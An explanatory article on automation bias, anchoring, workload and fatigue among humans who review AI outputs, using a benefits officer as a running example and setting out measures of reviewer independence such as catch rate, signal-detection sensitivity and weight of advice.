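# Workload, anchoring and fatigue in human review of AI outputs

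## What a human reviewer of AI outputs is for, and how the reviewer comes to defer

In human review of AI outputs, a person must accept, change or reject what an AI system produces, either before it takes effect or soon afterwards. Hospitals use it for software that reads scans, employers for software that ranks applicants, and public agencies for software that assesses claims. Programmers do it when an AI agent asks permission to delete a file. Some laws require it, including the European Union's AI Act. The arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", and the human is there because the system will sometimes be wrong and a person may notice. Whether they notice depends on how far they judge the case for themselves, and experiments since the 1990s have found that people often defer to the system instead.

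A benefits officer in a city housing department, for example, acts as a reviewer when she opens a claim for rent support that software has already processed. The software has used the application, payslips and tenancy agreement, and the top of her screen shows its recommendation to refuse the claim because the applicant's income is too high. Below it are the documents and buttons to confirm, amend or reject the recommendation. A challenge is any act that disputes the recommendation, such as rejecting it, sending it to a supervisor or asking for a fresh run. The officer's independence is the degree to which her verdict depends on the documents rather than the recommendation. A fully independent officer would reach the same verdict if the software had recommended the opposite.

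### What a second judgment adds

Suppose the software handles 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. The officer, working from the documents alone, gets one claim in ten wrong, so she is less accurate than the software. She can still be useful if her mistakes are independent of the software's. She will then reach the right answer on 45 of the 50 bad recommendations and miss only five. Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she corrects or rejects, is 90 percent. She will also dispute 95 of the 950 good recommendations, a false rejection rate of 10 percent. If her verdict replaced the software's, the office would have 100 errors instead of 50. Her review reduces errors only if the office examines the 140 disagreements more closely.

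Now let her mistakes fall on the same claims as the software's. The share of claims on which both go wrong is

P(software wrong) × P(officer wrong, given that the software is wrong).

That product does not include the officer's overall accuracy. An officer who confirms every recommendation is right 95 percent of the time, more often than her independent colleague, but she catches none of the wrong recommendations.

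People and software may err in different places when they work independently. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) writes that people can hold about four items in working memory and tire under heavy caseloads, while software does not tire but can learn spurious patterns from its training data and become less accurate when the incoming data change. Sánchez presents this contrast as a framework because few studies directly compare the two kinds of failure. At the housing desk, a tired officer might overlook a page, while the software might misread an unusual tenancy. Pairing them loses its benefit if the officer takes her answer from the screen.

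### What wears independence away

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied cockpit automation, and their colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Work on AI hiring tools, such as *Michael is better than Mehmet*, still uses this definition. The bias leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes a commission error when she follows a wrong output. For example, the software counts one payslip twice and recommends refusing a claim, and she confirms the refusal although the file shows the duplicate. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, she pays a claim although the tenancy has ended, because no alert prompted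 her to check.

Overreliance is a broader term than automation bias. It means accepting a wrong output for any reason, while underreliance means rejecting a correct one. An officer who reads the whole file, misjudges it and accepts a wrong output may be overrelying without any automation bias.

Anchoring is the pull of a value or answer seen first on a later judgment. If the software proposes 410 a month and the documents support 600, an anchored officer works through the documents, finds the figure low, and settles on 450. Although she checked the evidence, the software's figure still pulled her answer down. A score alone can have this effect. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* gives the example of a detector's reading of "AI content: 87%", which a teacher sees before assessing the essay in detail. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its surroundings place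 on limited attention and working memory. A forty-page file, a ringing phone and payslips buried three menus deep leave the officer less capacity to check the software's answer, but they do not push her towards any particular answer.

All of this can happen on the first claim of the morning, but other conditions build up over a shift. Vigilance decrement means that the longer people watch for rare signals, such as the one forged payslip in a week of genuine ones, the worse they get at detecting them. It can occur even when a person makes no decisions. Decision fatigue is the claim, which researchers dispute, that people put less effort into their decisions and make worse ones after making many in a row. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe something close to both called "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents approve one permission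 request after another until they stop paying attention to what they approve.

Employers create volume pressure when they assign more cases than a reviewer can examine properly in the time allowed. If a claim takes fifteen minutes to read and the office assigns forty a day, the reviewer has ten hours of work, which even an alert reviewer cannot finish in a seven-hour day. Employers also create penalties for challenging the AI's output, and these need not be formal. On a busy day, it is enough of a penalty that a rejection requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature while a confirmation requires one click.

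### The flight-simulator experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the procedure. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and displayed the action to take. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map never would. The aid failed on twelve events. It did not announce six of them, and for the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

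Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 percent, but a mean of 2.44 misses works out at 59.)

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presented the result to the industry as a warning about modern cockpit design, but the totals are less one-sided. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, aided students made 83.03 correct responses and unaided students 71.85. On the twelve events where the aid failed, aided students made about six fewer correct responses than unaided students. Over all 100 events, aided students made 88.67 correct responses and unaided students 83.68. But the aid itself was right on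 88. The aided students corrected between five and six of its twelve failures and got wrong about five events that it had handled correctly. For anyone judging a review desk, the fact that they did almost no better than the aid alone should be more troubling than the missed gauges.

The aided students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 percent, when it was 94 percent both for announcing events and for giving correct directives. They followed it despite underestimating it, so blind faith does not explain their deference. Those who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

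Students in a psychology laboratory have little at stake, so results from working pilots matter. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised aircraft through scenarios with similar opportunities for error. Instructions meant to make the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this post hoc analysis cannot establish cause and effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never been on the display, so reviewers who say they checked a file may also be mistaken.

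In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed that limits on attention explain why people fail to check even infallible gauges. In their account, complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of an automated task, occurs when several tasks run at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena that share causes in attention and decision-making. The joystick task in the 1999 experiment fits this account well, as does a benefits officer answering the telephone while she confirms claims.

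### What the clinical reviews added

Medical researchers studied the subject next. A radiotherapy review, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision and followed the system's wrong advice in 6 percent of cases. According to *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, clinicians in another study accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. The two percentages measure different things, because the 6 percent covers only cases in which clinicians gave up a right answer, the narrowest and least ambiguous form of deference.

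Goddard and colleagues reviewed the clinical studies in 2012 to find out who defers and when. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises that review as finding that a general predisposition to trust was the strongest driver of deference, while experience and confidence in one's own judgment offered some protection. Complex tasks, heavy workload and time pressure made deference more likely. Lyell and Coiera amended the attention account in 2017 because people with only one task to do also showed automation bias, which was more closely related to cognitive load than to multitasking. People placed more undue trust in outputs that were harder to verify.

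Romeo and Conti then examined 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Expertise gave only partial protection. In one experiment, thirty physicians read electrocardiograms. When the page showed a wrong automated diagnosis, accuracy fell from about 85 to 42 percent among cardiology fellows and from 86 to 27 percent among the other physicians. People with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, those with almost none tended to avoid it, and only those with extensive knowledge struck a balance. In a hiring experiment, participants who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

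Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, participants followed advice selectively, when it matched a stereotype they already held. At similarly low scores, they were more willing to end the contract of a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than of one with a Dutch name. A reviewer like that sometimes overrules the system but is not independent by the definition used here, because the verdict depends on prejudice and not on the evidence in the case. A supervisor counting overrides might mistake them for independence. The other 32 studies also need some discounting, because Romeo and Conti searched for papers that mention automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, and such a search will find the phenomenon more often than a random sample of review desks would.

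It is also unclear whether people defer to advice because it comes from a machine. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with a prediction, which the experimenters attributed to an AI for one group and to humans for the other, and half of the predictions were wrong. On average, people agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones, and the attribution made no significant difference. Pearson and colleagues infer that participants used the guidance strategically, relying on it when it was useful. That inference is doubtful, because people in an earlier study who saw no predictions got 67 percent of such faces right, and someone with that accuracy who ignored the predictions would still have agreed with about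 27 of the correct ones and 13 of the wrong ones. Compared with that baseline, the guidance raised agreement by about four faces in each set, whether it was right or wrong. In an economic trust game that Romeo and Conti cover, however, participants did rely more on advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

Sánchez grades the clinical evidence by strength and rates most of the evidence of harm as "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or a design open to confounding. The most quoted figures come from a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced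 ones. No product in clinical use is wrong that often, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the figures show that specialists are susceptible to wrong suggestions but not how large the effect is in a working clinic. A smaller study of ten British screening readers measured errors of omission. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it.

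The evidence of benefit, by contrast, comes from large trials. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. A person working with AI often does better than the person alone, as the aided students did in the simulator. The objection to a reviewer who defers is therefore that the reviewer adds little to the system, when that addition is what an office pays for.

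### Why deferring can be reasonable

A check takes effort every time but helps only when the system is wrong. It is worth making when *p × q × L* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance that an output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check exposes the error, *L* is the loss this prevents and *c* is the effort of checking. At the housing desk, 5 percent of recommendations are wrong and the officer has a 90 percent chance of spotting each error, so she finds one for every 22 claims she reads. At fifteen minutes a claim, that takes about five and a half hours. If the vendor improves the software until only 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, she has to read 111 claims to find each error, which takes nearly 28 hours.

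Her disagreements also become less likely to be right as the software improves. When it got 50 claims in 1,000 wrong, she disagreed with it 140 times and was right in 45 of them, about a third. When it gets ten wrong, she catches nine and disputes 99 good recommendations, so she is right in one disagreement out of twelve. An officer who knows those odds and lets a recommendation stand despite a doubt is judging the odds correctly.

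That arithmetic applies to the average claim, though, and specific evidence, such as a duplicated payslip in the file, should outweigh it. But the reviewer finds such evidence only by making the check that the general odds give her reason to skip. In the 1999 experiment, students could see the contrary evidence at a glance and knew it was reliable, so it is hard to excuse those who followed all six wrong directives. In much office review, contrary evidence is harder to get. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain why AI has helped with some clinical tasks and not others. A radiologist can quickly inspect a flagged spot on a scan, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, access to the language model GPT-4 barely changed their diagnostic scores, which were 76 percent with it and 74 without,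 although the model alone scored 92. Perhaps the physicians could not tell when to believe it, but Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis, and the trial did not test it.

As an AI system improves, its reviewer has less reason to look for errors and gets less practice in finding them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983: as the machine does more, the operator's skill and grasp of the situation decay, leaving the operator least prepared to step in when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents, arguing that oversight degrades the overseer. According to NASA slides on how people respond when automation fails, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it does not.

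There is little direct evidence that skill decays. Sánchez found one study, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. When they worked without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could account for some of the drop. It is still a large drop for three months, and it occurred among experienced practitioners. A benefits officer who joins after the software arrives may never build up the skill.

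### Who sets the conditions

Telling reviewers to be more careful may not stop them from confirming everything. Skitka's second experiment tested several ways to reduce errors, with 144 students flying alone or in pairs. Instructing participants that they *must* verify each directive did not significantly reduce errors, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside every directive or adding a second crew member. Teaching participants about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

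Emphasising reviewers' responsibility has had mixed results. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, cites earlier work in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulations. Mosier's pilots, however, did not respond to it. In the hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly people checked, but warning them that the AI could err made them check more. Training also has limits. All 44 physicians in a trial that Sánchez reviews had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but those who received erroneous suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. Because the trial included no untrained physicians, it cannot show how much worse they would have done.

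The weak results make sense because the officer controls so little of the process. She does not choose how many claims arrive, whether the recommendation appears before or after she has read the file, how long she sits at the screen, or what happens to her when she disagrees. She does not set the terms of the inequality above either. The minutes in *c* come out of her day and count against her target, while the loss in *L* falls on a tenant she will probably never meet. If her supervisor measures claims closed per hour, reading carefully lowers her measured performance, while wrongly refusing a claim does not. She can follow her incentives, with no lapse of character or attention, and still review nothing. An unusually conscientious officer will resist for a while, but an office cannot count on filling forty desks with such people.

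Mitchell and colleagues make the same complaint about AI agents, saying that oversight falls almost entirely on users who lack the means to do it. They want developers to build in points of friction and interfaces that help an overseer understand again what the agent is doing. They ask organisations that deploy agents to provide training in the signs of fatigue, rotate staff to protect attention, and assign work that keeps reviewers' own skills in use. Their position paper draws these measures from older research on automation and does not test them on AI agents.

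## Defining success and measuring a reviewer's independence

To tell whether changing any of these conditions helped, an office first needs a definition of success. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, offer two. The person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone, or they must do no worse than the person alone. The first definition suits an office that could let the AI decide by itself and wants to know what the reviewer adds. The second suits an office that has to keep a person in the process and wants to be sure that the AI has not made her decisions worse.

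### Meeting one goal and missing the other

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent, which meets the second goal but not the first. When the same set-up used bird photographs instead, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the two together 90, which meets both. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, physicians with a failing AI met the first goal but not the second, doing better than the AI but worse than physicians working unaided.

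Either goal can be too easy to meet. If the software is more accurate than an officer, she can meet the second goal by confirming every recommendation without opening a file, though she misses the first because she only equals the software. The first goal is easy when the software is bad, because a reviewer who catches only some of its many errors still improves on it. An office that insists on both goals requires the reviewer and software together to do at least as well as the better of the two would alone.

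Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI outscored people alone by 0.64, but scored 0.23 lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That benchmark is stricter than the AI alone, because in some experiments the person outscored the AI.

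The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat people working alone by 0.46. The team fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it, though they did not test this. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the benefits officer does. But results varied enormously between experiments, and few experiments resembled an office that gives disputed cases a second examination. The comparison may also slightly exaggerate the shortfall, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher of their measured scores tends to partly reflect luck.

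*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the earlier work for generative AI, with similar results. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone or AI alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown, but it has not gone away. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this finding is exploratory and does not establish cause. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some extraction errors may remain.

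### Agreement, catch rate and signal detection

The easiest figure for an office to compute is raw agreement:

agreement = outputs confirmed ÷ outputs reviewed

The rate at which people agree with the AI can be measured without knowing the right answers, but it reveals little about the accuracy of their final decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3 to 100 percent, depending on which third of its outputs they overrule. If housing software is right on 95 percent of claims and reviewers agree with it 95 percent of the time, their final accuracy could be anything from 90 to 100 percent.

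Once the office knows which outputs were wrong, it can also compute the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs rejected) and the false rejection rate (the share of right ones rejected). It needs both, since an officer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Even with both, it is still unclear whether a reviewer whose catch rate has risen has become better at seeing errors or just more suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, points out that accuracy is ambiguous in the same way, although the two changes call for different remedies.

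Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out faint signals, separates them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. Suppose that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. The impressions from right outputs form a bell curve, and those from wrong outputs form a second bell curve further along the same scale. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, marks how strong the impression must be before she rejects. Both follow from the two rates:

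*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false rejection rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer with a *d′* of zero is guessing. A positive *c* means she is reluctant to reject, and a negative *c* means she rejects readily. Sign conventions differ between studies, so they need checking before results are compared. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative criterion means a tendency to accept the AI's advice.

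### Two reviewers and 1,000 outputs

Two hypothetical reviewers each see 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. One judges independently, catching 80 percent of the wrong outputs and rejecting 5 percent of the right ones. The other is anchored on the AI's answer, catching 40 percent of the wrong outputs and rejecting 2 percent of the right ones. Each rejected output goes to a second examination, which for simplicity is assumed to be always correct.

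| | Independent reviewer | Anchored reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 10 | 30 |
| Right outputs rejected | 47.5 | 19 |
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 96% |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 46% | 51% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.40 | 1.15 |

The anchored reviewer lets through three times as many errors as the independent one, but a manager who judged them by agreement would prefer her, because she agrees with the AI more often, by five percentage points. The second examination also upholds a larger share of her challenges, because she disputes only the plainest cases. Accuracy can mislead too. If the office dropped the second examination and let each rejection reverse the recommendation, the anchored reviewer would be right on 95.1 percent of cases and the independent one on about 94.3 percent, compared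 with 95 percent for the AI alone.

Accuracy favours the anchored reviewer because it counts a wrongly rejected output as being as bad as a missed error. A criterion should reflect what the two mistakes cost and how rare errors are, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. For a review desk, the best criterion is

*c* = (1 ÷ *d′*) × ln[(right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)]

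There are 19 right outputs here for each wrong one. If a missed error and a false rejection do equal harm, the independent reviewer's best criterion is about 1.2, so at 0.40 she rejects far too readily. If a missed error does seven times as much harm, 0.40 is just right. A high criterion alone therefore does not prove that a review is bad. The fall in sensitivity is harder to justify, because whatever the relative harm of the two mistakes, a reviewer does better when she can tell wrong outputs from right ones more clearly.

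In the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues, participants who believed that their guidance came from an AI agreed with it on 48.4 of 80 faces. Their average catch rate was 55 percent and their average false rejection rate was 24 percent, which give a *d′* of about 0.85 and a *c* of about 0.3. Someone who ignored the guidance and was as accurate as the unguided participants would have a *d′* of about 0.88 and a *c* of zero. The guidance therefore shifted the criterion and left sensitivity almost unchanged, although the agreement figure alone might suggest healthy scepticism. These estimates come from group averages, and individuals may have differed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) likewise warns that two ways of presenting an AI's help can produce equal accuracy while changing how much evidence people require.

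The simple signal detection formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. They also fail when a reviewer catches every error in a small set, because *z* has no finite value at 0 or 100 percent. A fall in *d′* might come from deference, tiredness or a harder batch of cases, and *d′* alone can't be used to tell which.

### Measures that need a first verdict

To separate deference from lack of skill, an office has to know what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. If she confirms a correct recommendation, she may have trusted it wisely or simply reached the same answer. For this reason Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. They proposed two measures:

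relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong

A reviewer who always follows the AI scores 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second, and one who never changes their initial answer scores the reverse.

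Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people judging hotel reviews, with an AI that was right on half of them. Among those who saw no explanations, relative self-reliance was 72 percent and relative AI reliance 30 percent. When the AI disagreed with them, then, they kept their first verdict about equally often whether it was right (72 percent) or wrong (70 percent). The researchers took the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it seems more like stubbornness. With explanations, relative AI reliance rose to 39 percent while relative self-reliance hardly changed, so people who saw explanations did distinguish a little between right and wrong advice.

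Both measures leave out every case in which the first verdict matches the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defends this restriction because such cases give no clear sign of reliance. It also defines the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. This measure also ignores who was right. But the omitted cases matter to an office because they include those where the officer and the software make the same mistake, and these cost a tenant just as much money. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, shows that the older way of counting classifies such shared mistakes as overreliance even if the AI did not change the person's answer. All but two of the studies tested novices, which limits what they show about professional reviewers.

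For amounts rather than yes-or-no verdicts, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (AI's figure − first figure)

Suppose the housing officer works out 600 a month from the documents, then sees the software's 410 and settles on 450. Her weight of advice is 150 ÷ 190, or 0.79. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, report that studies typically find a mean of about 0.3. They warn that such a mean could come from a reviewer who ignores the advice in 70 percent of cases and adopts it fully in the rest, rather than one who always moves 30 percent of the way toward it. Offices should therefore look at the spread of weights as well as the mean.

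The mean weight depends heavily on how the analyst calculates it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight on a company's AI of 0.65 when a fitted model pools all the forecasts and 0.38 when the analysts average by participant. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment, reports 0.51 among participants who revised their choice and 0.41 when the 77 who never did are included. The formula also fails when a person's first figure equals the AI's, because it then divides by zero. A high weight is not in itself a fault, because good advice should move people towards the correct figure.

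That last problem affects most discussions of overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note a contradiction in the usual definition. A human-AI team that outperforms the person alone but not the AI alone, like the people hunting for fake reviews, apparently should have followed the AI more. Yet most of that team's mistakes may come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that it should have followed the AI less. Guo and colleagues remove the contradiction by defining the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare real people with a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information.

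Their method splits the lost performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases, even if the overall frequency is right. The two losses need different remedies. Reviewers who misjudge how often the AI errs may only need to be told its accuracy, while those who cannot pick out its errors need better evidence or more reason to examine it. Few offices will manage the full calculation, because it requires first verdicts, right answers and a model of what a rational person could infer.

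### What to record before launch

Testing either goal requires knowing the reviewers' unaided accuracy and the AI's error rate on the same cases. An office should measure both before reviewers start to see the AI's answers. It can take past cases whose right answers it has since established, remove any trace of the AI, and have the future reviewers decide them at their normal pace. It then runs the AI on the same cases. Cases that went to appeal have reliable answers but are often unusual, so the office should add ordinary ones and establish their answers by careful audit.

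A test of a reviewer's independence should record results case by case, because total error counts for the person and the software do not show whether they err on the same claims. These records also help to explain a low catch rate later. A reviewer might catch only 40 percent of the AI's errors with its answer on screen. If she judged 80 percent of those claims correctly when working alone, seeing the answer has halved her catch rate. If she judged only 40 percent correctly when working alone, the AI has not lowered her catch rate, and she needs training or clearer documents.

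Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used such a baseline with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In about 7 percent of consultations, an expert replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one. Since all the experts had the AI the second time, some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency. An office can check for this by having a few reviewers repeat the cases unaided.

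The office has to measure the AI's error rate on its own cases, and again whenever the software changes, because a vendor's figure comes from other people's cases. Researchers often skip this step. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* came with a score for the AI alone. Reviewers' unaided accuracy is harder to establish after launch, because by then they may have lost practice, as the Polish endoscopists perhaps did.

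### When nobody knows the right answer

Some outputs have no correct answer to check against, such as a judgment on whether a tenant's circumstances are "exceptional". Asking reviewers how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for such a check. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, found that students accepted 62.4 percent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, and that their perceived reliance matched their logged behaviour poorly. A brief prompt to reflect improved the match and cut acceptance of wrong advice to 39.7 percent.

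Blind reviewers give a better check. Two or more people judge the same sample without seeing the AI's answer or each other's, and the office measures how often they agree. It must allow for chance. If each refuses 10 percent of claims at random, they will still agree on 82 percent of them. Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

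An observed agreement of 91 percent then gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If blind reviewers agree only slightly more often than expected by chance, their verdicts cannot serve as a standard for judging other reviewers.

The same sample can show how much the AI's recommendation influences reviewers. Suppose reviewers who don't see the recommendation agree with the AI on 86 percent of claims, and those who do see it agree on 96 percent of the same claims. If the office assigned reviewers to the two groups at random, the ten-point difference comes from seeing the recommendation. This difference measures lost independence but doesn't show whether the loss did harm, because the AI may have corrected some of the reviewers' mistakes.

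Blind verdicts can also settle cases. In the scheme that *Beyond AI advice* models, one person judges without seeing the AI's answer, and a second person decides wherever the two differ. For yes-or-no questions, if people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, the scheme is right with probability

*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*

If an officer is right on 90 percent of claims and the software is right on 95 percent, sending the claims they disagree on to a second officer would bring accuracy to 98.1 percent, compared with 95 percent for the software alone. The second officer would see 140 of every thousand claims.

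The calculation assumes that all three make mistakes independently, but people who share a training course and a rulebook do not. Blind reviewers may agree because they learned the same wrong rule, or disagree because the rule can reasonably be read in more than one way. If the application form has no question about income from a lodger, two officers and the software can all agree on the wrong amount.

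## Setting how many cases a reviewer gets and how long each one takes

An officer who catches 80 percent of wrong recommendations in an unhurried trial will catch fewer in her daily work if she has a third as much time for each one. Offices often don't choose a caseload, and reviewers have to review however many outputs the software produces.

### What hurry does to a verdict

A hurried reviewer reads less of each file, so her prior expectations have more influence on her decision. Suppose that 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, which makes the odds of an error 1 to 19 before she reads anything, and that a payslip contradicting the recommendation is five times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. One such payslip raises the odds to 5 to 19, a 21 percent chance of error. A second, if it is independent evidence, raises them to 25 to 19, or 57 percent.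 A reviewer who reasons soundly and rejects whenever an error is more likely than not will therefore confirm the recommendation if she has time for only one payslip and reject it if she has time for both.

The signal detection formulas give the same result, because a reviewer who reads less has a lower *d′*. If a missed error again does seven times as much harm as a false rejection, and hurrying lowers the independent reviewer's *d′* from 2.5 to 1, her best criterion rises from 0.40 to 1.0 and her catch rate falls from 80 to 31 percent. She is right to defer more when she knows so little about each case, and telling her to be more sceptical would mostly produce false rejections.

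Confirming is also the officer's quickest option. If a rejection takes twenty minutes to write up, an officer who is behind will not get to some of her other claims, and a target for claims closed also penalizes her for the delay.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on real caseloads at patent offices, where promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. No AI was involved, and a promotion may change more than the hours, but one would expect people short of time to search less and grant more.

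### Experiments with a clock

Experiments that combine time pressure with AI advice give less consistent results. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one equally often, in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. However, they moved further towards the AI's figure under the countdown, 0.54 of the way compared with 0.48 without it, and this difference was statistically significant. When they abandoned a correct estimate, they ended up 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. That difference could be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

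The AI also seemed to reduce the effect of time pressure on the experts' accuracy. Working alone, they were off by 13.6 points on average without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. Hurried experts with the AI were therefore more accurate than unhurried experts without it. This gives managers some reason to hurry people if only average accuracy matters, but it is a poor argument for hurrying reviewers whose job is to find the AI's mistakes.

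Other experiments have found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less when time was critical. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which participants were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. People in a hurry may stick with whichever answer came first, because they need time to reconsider their own decision or to doubt an AI's answer that was on the screen from the start. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but if it is right, the benefits officer is in a worse position than someone who decides first, because her screen opens with the recommendation.

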